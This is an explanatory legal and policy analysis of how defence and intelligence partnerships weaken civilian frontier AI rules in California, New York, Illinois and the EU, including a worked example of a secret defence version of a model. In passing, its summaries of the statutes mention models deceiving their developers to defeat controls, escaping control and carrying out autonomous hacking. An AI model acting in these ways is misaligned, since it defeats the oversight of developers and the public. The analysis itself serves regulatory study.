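# National Security Exemptions and Frontier AI Rules: What the Privacy Record Predicts

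## What are the civilian rules on frontier AI, and how do national security agencies work with developers?

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure requirements on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, individual states had passed such laws by the autumn of 2026, but Congress had not. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) in July 2026.

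Companies covered by civilian AI safety laws also sell defence and intelligence agencies access to their models and let government laboratories test models before public release, in more than one allied country. Civilian officials enforce the safety laws mostly through documents that companies publish or file. Security agencies keep much of their business with the companies secret. Both relationships often concern the same model.

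### Which companies and models the laws cover

All three state laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so work done after the main training run can push a model over the threshold, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large developers face the heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,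 Meta and Microsoft.

Computing power is a rough measure of capability, and a model that reaches the same abilities with less training compute does not legally count as a frontier model. California's legislators partly acknowledged this problem in their findings, which accept that models behind the frontier may pose serious risks and need a law of their own (AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

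The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover ordinary harms such as fraud by a human user, biased decisions or bad medical advice.

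### What developers have to do

Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, for example, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from its own staff's use of a model. The company decides how to address each topic the laws list. A developer that fails to keep its published commitments breaks the law, but it can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

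None of the three laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. New York's original version had banned release when it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendment removed that ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit, and cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois then included the audit requirement in its own law.

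Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card, the technical summary that many companies already publish, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information.

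Large developers must also send the state regulator summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with model weights. It also covers a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. Public records laws do not cover these filings in any of the three states, so the public gets at most an anonymised yearly summary.

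Only the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers. Both bar frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and both require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a small group even at a large company. New York's law had a broader section, but legislators deleted it in the amendment.

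| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
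| Deadline where life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Official incident summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under these sections for failing to do so. The penalties are modest for large developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of their yearly revenue. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts before they operate a frontier model in the state, and fine them $1,000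 for each day they fail to file.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three statutes amount to a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "de facto national compliance standard", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the core duties better, because long passages of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's wording clause for clause. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties, audits and employee protection.

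The European Union's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. The heavier duties, such as risk evaluation and serious-incident reporting, apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Brookings notes that providers give their safety plans to regulators privately. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

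Supporters of the American approach defend it as a way of learning. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the pace of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. National security work could interfere most with the checking, which depends on officials and outsiders seeing what the company did.

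### Three kinds of partnership

A national security partnership is a contract, testing agreement or intelligence-sharing arrangement that links a developer or regulator to a defence or intelligence agency.

Under a supply contract, an agency pays for a model or for work built on one. The developer may adapt the model, run it on a classified network and agree terms on what the agency may do with it. In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That maximum is 200 times the most California can fine a developer for one violation. Actual payments may be lower, but the comparison gives some idea of a developer's incentives when a customer's wishes conflict with a state duty.

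Government testing works differently, because the agency examines the model and the developer wants its findings. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 giving CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CAISI's own evaluations were to be unclassified, and an executive order of June 2026 deals with classified testing. A developer can learn from a classified test that its model is dangerous in a way it had missed, and may then be unable to publish the details.

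The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information and test models together, and in 2025 both tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Britain's AI Security Institute is a civilian body, but it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. A foreign government may therefore hold findings about an American company's model that it has no duty to report to California or New York.

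### How a duty can leak

A leak occurs when a national security partnership makes a civilian duty no longer binding, in law or in practice. This can happen in five ways.

1. **Scope.** The activity is outside the law from the start. The state laws, for instance, define "deploy" so that handing a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count, and a transparency report is not yet due.
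2. **Contract.** The law applies until a government contract demands something incompatible, and then yields. SB 53 has a strict-conflict clause of this kind for federal contracts.
3. **Secrecy.** The duty still binds, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has met it. All three states let developers redact published documents where national security makes that necessary.
4. **Substitution.** Another standard takes the duty's place. A state may treat a company as compliant because it meets a federal rule (deemed compliance), or federal law may displace the state law altogether (preemption).
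5. **Pressure.** The legal text stays as it was, and an agency uses its weight as a customer or its power as a government to change what the developer does.

The routes can overlap. A contract may contain a secrecy term, and a substitute federal standard may involve classified testing. But they differ in how much an outsider can see. Anyone can find the openings for scope, contract and substitution by reading the statutes. Secrecy removes the evidence of its effects. Pressure may leave no evidence, or only evidence that looks like ordinary corporate policy. If an agency persuades a company to weaken its safeguards, and the company amends its framework and publishes a justification, the company has complied with the law. The attorney general can then enforce only the weaker version.

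Some gaps in these laws come from their narrow scope and have nothing to do with security agencies. Brandon Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Such gaps are easy to foresee, because an autonomous break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage will usually fall outside the law's definition of an incident.

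*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law could protect the public better than the state laws do. This substitution would count as a leak only if the federal law worked through a security partnership that absorbed the civilian duty.

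A gap in a statute is also weak evidence that anyone will use it. A contract clause may never come up in a real conflict, and a company may publish everything it could have redacted. California's law has been in force for eleven months, the other two have not taken effect, and the first official summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so the AI record alone is too short to show which routes matter.

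Privacy law has a much longer record. For decades legislatures have required telephone companies, police forces and government departments to protect personal information, while making exceptions in the same statutes for intelligence and security work. Inspectors general, auditors and courts have since reviewed many of the results, including some that agencies had kept secret for years. The question is whether the five routes mattered in practice under privacy law, and how far the answer applies to companies whose duty is to manage a model's risks rather than protect a customer's records.

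## Where do the American state laws give way to federal partners?

The comparison with privacy law depends on what the AI statutes leave to federal partners. SB 53 accommodates them in a definition, in its publishing and reporting rules, and in a closing section outside the code chapter that contains the main duties.

### The federal clauses in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by AGORA, excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Most of the law's heavier duties, including the framework, the risk summaries and the filings on internal use, depend on this definition. If an agency lawfully used a model in a cyber operation that caused $2 billion of damage, the developer would have had no duty under SB 53 to plan for that outcome.

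The text is unclear on whether the exclusion also covers a company's own work for an agency. A broad reading would treat a contractor's work as part of the government's activity. A narrower reading, which excludes only the government's own conduct, fits the words better, because the definition names the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model as the source of risk and lists federal activity as an exception. On the narrower reading, a developer that removes safeguards from a model for an agency must still consider whether someone could steal that version. The exclusion covers only "lawful" activity, but to enforce that limit a state attorney general would have to show that a federal operation broke the law, probably without seeing the details.

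The definition also affects which events developers must report and which employee disclosures the Act protects.

| What someone might report | Does it depend on "catastrophic risk"? |
|---|---|
| Incident: death or injury after unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | No |
| Incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes |
| Incident: death or injury from loss of control of a model | No |
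| Incident: a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Whistleblower: a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Whistleblower: a breach of the Act | Not directly |

If an agency lost control of a model and one person died, the developer would have to report this once it found out, even if the agency had been using the model lawfully. If the model instead worked as intended in a lawful operation that killed 60 people, the developer would have nothing to report. The deception category covers only a model that deceives its own developer, so it would not cover a model on a classified network that deceived the agency's staff.

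An employee who reports a breach of the Act does not have to identify a catastrophic risk. But many of the Act's duties concern catastrophic risk, and if another clause removes a duty, there is no breach of it to report. An employee who makes an honest mistake still has some protection, because the test is reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred.

Section 5(d), the strict-conflict clause, is the broadest of the federal clauses. It makes SB 53 give way "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The words "to the extent" limit this to the incompatible duty, so the rest of the Act stays in force. The Act does not define "strictly conflicts", but "strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both the contract and the Act.

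Section 5(d) can apply to a contract with a civilian department that does not concern national security. The contract can also postdate the Act, and the developer may itself have asked for the term that causes the conflict. But the section covers only contracts made directly between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contractor or cloud company buys the model and supplies it to the agency, the developer's promise of confidentiality is to that company, and section 5(d) does not apply on its face. It does not cover a contract with an allied government either.

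A developer that relies on section 5(d) does not have to notify the state, justify its decision in writing or keep a record of it. But a developer that redacts part of a published document on national security grounds must keep the original for five years and describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the security concern permits. SB 53 gives no official an express right to inspect the originals, so the attorney general would need powers from outside the Act to get them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators.

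California may also accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal standard does not have to require any reports to California. A developer that opts for the federal standard must declare this to the office, and failing to meet that standard then counts as a breach of the California Act. This makes even voluntary federal guidance enforceable against a developer that opts in. The substitution covers only incident reporting, so the requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and filings on internal use would still apply.

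California's SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports and developers' filings from the state's public records law, and its yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise national security. State officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the law does not provide for federal agencies to share information with California.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, so a rival company or an advocacy group cannot ask a judge what "strictly conflicts" means. An employee can sue over retaliation, however, and that case might force a developer to defend its reading of the contract clause in public.

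### How the clauses entered the bill

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, though he said state action should rest on evidence. He then commissioned an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 took up some of its recommendations.

The Assembly privacy committee approved an early version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. When the bill came back to the committee in September 2025, staff listed how amendments had narrowed it since that vote. One change was a new set of exemptions, including one for lawful federal activity. The only reason staff gave for the whole list was "to address opposition concerns". They did not say which opponent had asked for the federal exemption.

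The other changes on the list weakened the checks that might have exposed how developers used the exemptions. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. The contractor change matters particularly for defence work, since an outside tester who finds a problem now has no protection under the Act.

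Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, raised national security in a joint letter that staff quoted at length. They feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the filings from California's Office of Emergency Services, and they argued that it would be better to exempt sensitive information from disclosure than to make developers justify each redaction. The quoted passages contain no request for an exemption for federal contracts.

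The federal reporting standard has a clearer purpose. Staff thought it might lay the groundwork for a national reporting system, which suggests it was meant to avoid duplicate paperwork.

The strict-conflict clause has the widest potential effect of these provisions, but its origin is harder to trace. Staff summarized the bill in 34 numbered points, which covered the federal exclusion, the redaction rules and the federal reporting standard but not this clause. The drafters presumably wanted to spare developers from choosing between a state duty and a federal customer, but nothing in the staff analysis confirms this or gives another reason.

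### A worked example: a model modified for a defence agency

Suppose a large frontier developer fine-tunes one of its frontier models for a defence agency, which will run it on a classified network. The contract forbids the developer from revealing anything about the modified model, including that it exists.

The developer's framework still applies, because frameworks must cover a company's frontier models and a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. The contract's ban on disclosure does not conflict with the framework, since a company can test a model and protect its weights without disclosing anything. But if the contract also requires the developer to remove a safeguard that its framework promises, the two obligations conflict, and the contract overrides the promise for that model. The developer could avoid the conflict by rewriting its framework to exempt government versions,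 but it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A transparency report is due only when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a long evaluation at the agency would postpone the duty. The developer also has some control over whether the duty arises, because its framework describes how it decides that a modification is substantial. If the duty does arise, even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model exists, which the contract forbids. The conflict is therefore strict, and section 5(d) excuses the developer from publishing anything. If the contract protected only technical details, the developer could comply with both the contract and the law by publishing a redacted report, and section 5(d) would not excuse it.

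The periodic filings to the Office of Emergency Services cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The agency's use does not count, but the developer's engineers will probably run the modified model while they build it. The redaction clause does not apply, because it covers documents that a developer publishes and these filings are confidential. The developer's contract therefore determines whether it may tell the state office about the model in confidence. If the contract bans all disclosure, the developer can leave this model out. The state would still receive a filing about the developer's other models and could not tell that one was missing.

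Suppose the agency loses control of the model and someone dies. This incident is reportable whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for federal activity does not remove it. The developer has 15 days to report after discovering the incident, but it may never learn of one on a classified network. If it does, the contract forbids a report to California, and the duty to report again gives way. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act does not require the authority to be a state one, so the developer could probably comply by telling a federal one. Committee staff understood the 24-hour warning as an addition to the 15-day report.

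The ban on materially false or misleading statements probably still applies in full, because a contract that requires a developer to stay silent does not require it to lie. If the developer announced that all its models followed its framework when the defence version did not, it could not use the contract as a defence, because it could have made a narrower statement or none. Its only defence would be that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

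Employees are in a more difficult position. SB 53 bars the developer from enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from taking a qualifying concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If the defence contract requires the developer to keep its staff from disclosing information to state officials, that protection gives way. Reports inside the company should not conflict with the contract, and reports to a federal authority may not either, depending on its terms. Internal reports could still cause trouble, because the developer must share them with its officers and directors every quarter, and some of them may lack permission to see the project. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is not part of SB 53, so SB 53's contract clause does not affect it.

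California still requires the developer to test the model carefully in private and to make honest public statements about it, but the state may not know the model exists. The attorney general could sue over a breach of either duty, but no document that the developer has to file would prompt an investigation.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Later amendments aligned the act with California's SB 53. Illinois also started from California's wording but left out the contract clause.

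| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful federal activity excluded from catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act yields to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | Unclear: law-firm summaries list no such clause | No |
| National security redactions, with a description and five-year retention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal standard can replace a state duty | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting only | The whole Act, if the federal standard also requires audits |
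| Incident reports exempt from public disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent auditor with access to unredacted documents | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The New York column has a gap because it is unclear whether the state's law has a clause on federal contracts. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections headed "Duties and obligations", "Scope" and "Exceptions". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a scope limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and an exemption for academic research at accredited universities and for the state's Empire AI consortium. It lists no clause on federal contracts, but it also doesn't mention California's, so the omission is weak evidence that New York has none. If there is no such clause, the worked example would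 have much the same result in New York as in Illinois, except that New York has no auditor and its Act does not protect whistleblowers.

New York's regulator has the power to narrow these gaps. The Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it writes rules, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could, for example, ask developers to state in confidence whether a federal agreement had led them to withhold a report. The California and Illinois Acts give their agencies no comparable general power.

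The enacted Illinois text contains no equivalent of section 5(d). The clause was already missing from SB 3312, a bill of the same name that Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026. SB 3312 copied California's wording so closely that one condition still referred to reports to the "State of California". This makes the missing contract clause look more like a choice than an oversight, although the bill doesn't explain it. The Illinois Act came from SB 315, an older bill that the Senate amended in May 2026 with Edly-Allen as its chief sponsor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

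Because Illinois's law lacks this clause, a developer whose contract forbids it to acknowledge a model could lawfully publish nothing in California yet be in breach in Illinois, which will require transparency reports from January 2027. The developer could argue that federal law or the Constitution prevents a state from interfering with federal work, but it would have to make that argument to the attorney general or a court. It might also dispute whether Illinois can regulate a model that never enters the state. Illinois could still fill part of California's gap, since anything a developer publishes to satisfy one state is visible in the other.

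Illinois gives developers slightly more leeway before they must report. Its definition of deployment excludes handing over a model mainly for research, not just for development or evaluation, so an agency's research project might never trigger the reporting duty. The Act also defines a person as a private individual or nongovernmental body, so a federal agency that fine-tuned a model itself would not become a frontier developer.

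The yearly audit could do more than any other provision to expose missing documents. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe material departures from the framework and transparency duties. In the worked example, a competent auditor might notice that a modified model had no transparency report. To protect national security, the developer may impose measures such as confidentiality terms, limits on note-taking and a rule that the auditor reads documents only on the developer's premises. The Act does not say what happens if the documents are classified and the auditor has no clearance.

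The attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact it on the same national security grounds, so the state may not see all of even a full audit. Another section exempts any unredacted audit report those offices hold from public records law. Some drafters evidently expected the state to obtain complete copies, but the Act does not require developers to provide them.

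Employees have somewhat better protection in Illinois. The Act copies California's rules for safety staff and also amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a breach of the Act in good faith. An engineer on the defence project would qualify even without a safety role. Because no contract clause overrides these protections, a secrecy term could prevail only on federal grounds.

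Illinois gives developers more credit for meeting federal standards than California and New York do. A designated federal standard can replace only incident reporting in those two states, while a developer that meets one in Illinois complies with the entire Act to the extent that it meets the standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the standard must also require independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. This condition makes the provision hard to use, but if Congress or an agency adopted a qualifying standard, developers could meet it instead of the Act's own requirements.

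### Illinois SB 3444

Another Illinois bill would have treated a developer's relationship with a federal agency as evidence of safety. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, concerned liability for critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not have been liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report.

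A developer that had written a similar protocol would also have counted as meeting these conditions if it had a qualifying agreement with any federal agency. The agreement would have had to give the agency access to the developer's models, support evaluations of matters such as cyber and biological risk, and allow the government to release information about evaluations of publicly released models. The developer would have had to certify the agreement to the attorney general. Agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models would have had the same effect.

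Cunningham's bill did not require a model to pass the federal evaluation or the agency to publish anything. The agreement only had to allow publication, and only for publicly released models, so findings about a version built for a defence agency could have stayed secret. A developer might then have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois by letting a security agency test its models, whatever the agency found.

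Cunningham became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315 in May 2026. Under the resulting Act, such an agreement would not be enough by itself, because only a federal law, regulation or guidance document can substitute for the state's requirements.

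## What does the EU's exclusion for defence and national security cover?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out its exclusion for defence and national security in the article that defines its scope, whereas the American state laws accommodate federal partners in several separate clauses. Where the exclusion applies, a developer has no obligations under the Act, so it doesn't need to redact documents or prove a conflict with a contract. The scope of the exclusion depends on the meaning of "exclusively" and on whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models as well as the AI systems that contain them.

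### The exclusions in Article 2

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has three parts. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or agencies supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Third, it does not apply to systems not supplied in the EU if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes.

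The purpose clause also applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accordingly base the test on a system's purpose or use, not its user's identity. The words "in so far", like "to the extent" in California's strict-conflict clause, exclude the defence use and leave any other use of the same system under the Act.

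Paragraph 4 exempts international organisations and public authorities outside the EU from the Act when they use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The country or organisation must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, and the Commission leaves market surveillance authorities to judge those safeguards. The Commission thinks the exemption may also cover a private company that a foreign state entrusts with particular tasks. European bodies that receive the output must still use it lawfully. The paragraph does not mention intelligence sharing, so an allied intelligence agency would have to rely on paragraph 3.

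Paragraphs 6 and 8 deal with research. Paragraph 6 excludes systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025) reads this narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, because "sole" rules out a model with several uses and the Act's preamble contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. EU chemicals law similarly separates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from work to develop or scale up a product. On this reading, a company that uses a model internally to improve its commercial products cannot rely on paragraph 6.

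Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer that lets a government laboratory test an unreleased model as part of a security partnership may therefore be outside the Act without anyone invoking national security.

### Systems that move between military and civilian use

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains how to apply the word "exclusively". Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, to interpret the articles but cannot use them to override the articles. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaty leaves national security to member states and that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

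The recital separates three situations. If someone uses a military system for a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose, even temporarily, the new user must make the system comply with the Act. If a company sells a system for both defence and civilian purposes from the outset, the company must comply. If an agency uses a civilian system for defence, the Act does not cover that use. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers live biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, for both policing and national security. The company has to meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence agency can use the system to gather intelligence without following them.

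Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that suppliers to both the civilian and defence markets will have to develop at least two types of system. This seems too strong, since the recital lets an agency use the compliant civilian version. A supplier needs a second version only if the agency wants something the Act would not allow, or if the supplier wants to avoid the cost of compliance on defence work. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building a separate version to avoid that cost would pay.

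The rule for military systems that enter civilian use is harder to apply because it puts the burden on the new user. A police force that takes over a military system may know little about how its developer trained it. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that a check at this point comes too late for regulators to examine the data and assumptions behind the system. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. But nobody at EU level tracks a system as it moves from military to civilian use. The European Defence Fund pays for military AI research, and the Commission confirmed to Besliu that the fund's role ends there.

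### AI systems and general-purpose models

A model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and permissions. The EU's duties on frontier developers concern general-purpose models. The purpose clause in Article 2, paragraph 3 refers only to AI systems, while the research exclusions in paragraphs 6 and 8 refer to both systems and models. Amendments in 2026 changed other parts of Article 2 but not paragraph 3.

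Read literally, then, the purpose clause never releases a company from its duties as a model provider. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, because it keeps the model rules in force after a provider builds its model into a system. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen has that ability whether the customer is a bank or an air force.

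There are good arguments that the exclusion also covers models. The competence clause is not limited to systems, and a duty to give the European Commission the details of a model built for a member state's intelligence service could well affect that state's powers. It would also be odd for the Act to exclude a weapon but regulate its most important component. The omission of models may be an accident, since governments were already negotiating the military exclusion in 2021, two years before negotiators agreed separate rules for general-purpose models. But the competence clause protects only member states, so a developer with a Pentagon contract could not rely on it.

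The Commission has not resolved whether the exclusion covers models that have only military users. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not discuss defence or national security. The closest thing to an official position is a remark by Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Sioli said that military uses were outside the Act but that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could request information and get access to models for evaluation. Sioli's exclusion referred to "uses" and did not address models that have only military users.

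The guidelines' general rules still affect developers with both civilian and defence customers. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and counts everything the provider later does to it as development of the same model. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. If a developer already sells a model in Europe and fine-tunes a version for a defence agency, the defence version is the same model under this approach, and the developer's risk assessment should take it into account.

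The result changes if the agency or another contractor fine-tunes the model independently. Under the Commission's rough test, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently do. So for most agency-made versions, nobody takes on a provider's duties for the changes.

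| Situation | Rules on AI systems | Duties on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells one product to businesses and to a defence ministry | Apply, except to the ministry's defence use | Apply |
| A developer builds a defence-only system on a model it already sells in Europe | Excluded | Apply to the model; on the Commission's general approach they include the defence version |
| A developer supplies a model only to a member state's defence ministry | Excluded | Unclear: the purpose clause omits models, but the competence clause may protect the ministry |
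| A developer supplies a model only to the US military, outside Europe | Excluded or out of reach | Probably do not apply, because the model is not on the EU market |
| A police force starts using a military system | Apply from then on | Probably apply, because the model is now part of a system in civilian service |

Under the guidelines, it is hard to argue that a paid, secret delivery to a defence ministry does not place a model on the market. They include supply in the course of commercial activity, and one of their examples is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which could cover a classified network.

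In the earlier example of a secret defence version, the contract overrode California's law. The EU Act has no clause that would let a contract do this. If the AI Office asked a developer about such a version, the developer would have to argue that the exclusion covered it or risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. It is unclear whether the AI Office would ask, or whether the developer's government would let the developer answer.

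### The 2020 judgments

Two judgments by the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, on 6 October 2020 may also make the exclusion narrower than its text suggests. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), a British campaign group challenged orders that made telecommunications companies hand bulk records to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), campaigners and companies challenged French and Belgian rules that made providers keep data about customers' communications. Governments defended these measures by citing the treaty, which leaves national security to member states.

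The Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. EU privacy law does not cover what the state does on its own, without imposing duties on private providers, but it does cover a private provider's handling of data that the state requires it to keep or hand over. The Court also held in *La Quadrature du Net* that a state can order the blanket retention of data, for a limited period, only when a threat is genuine and present or foreseeable. It repeated this condition in *SpaceNet* and *Telekom Deutschland*. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) cites that later ruling as a limit on national security claims. In the *Schrems* judgments, the Court applied EU standards to foreign intelligence agencies' access to data.

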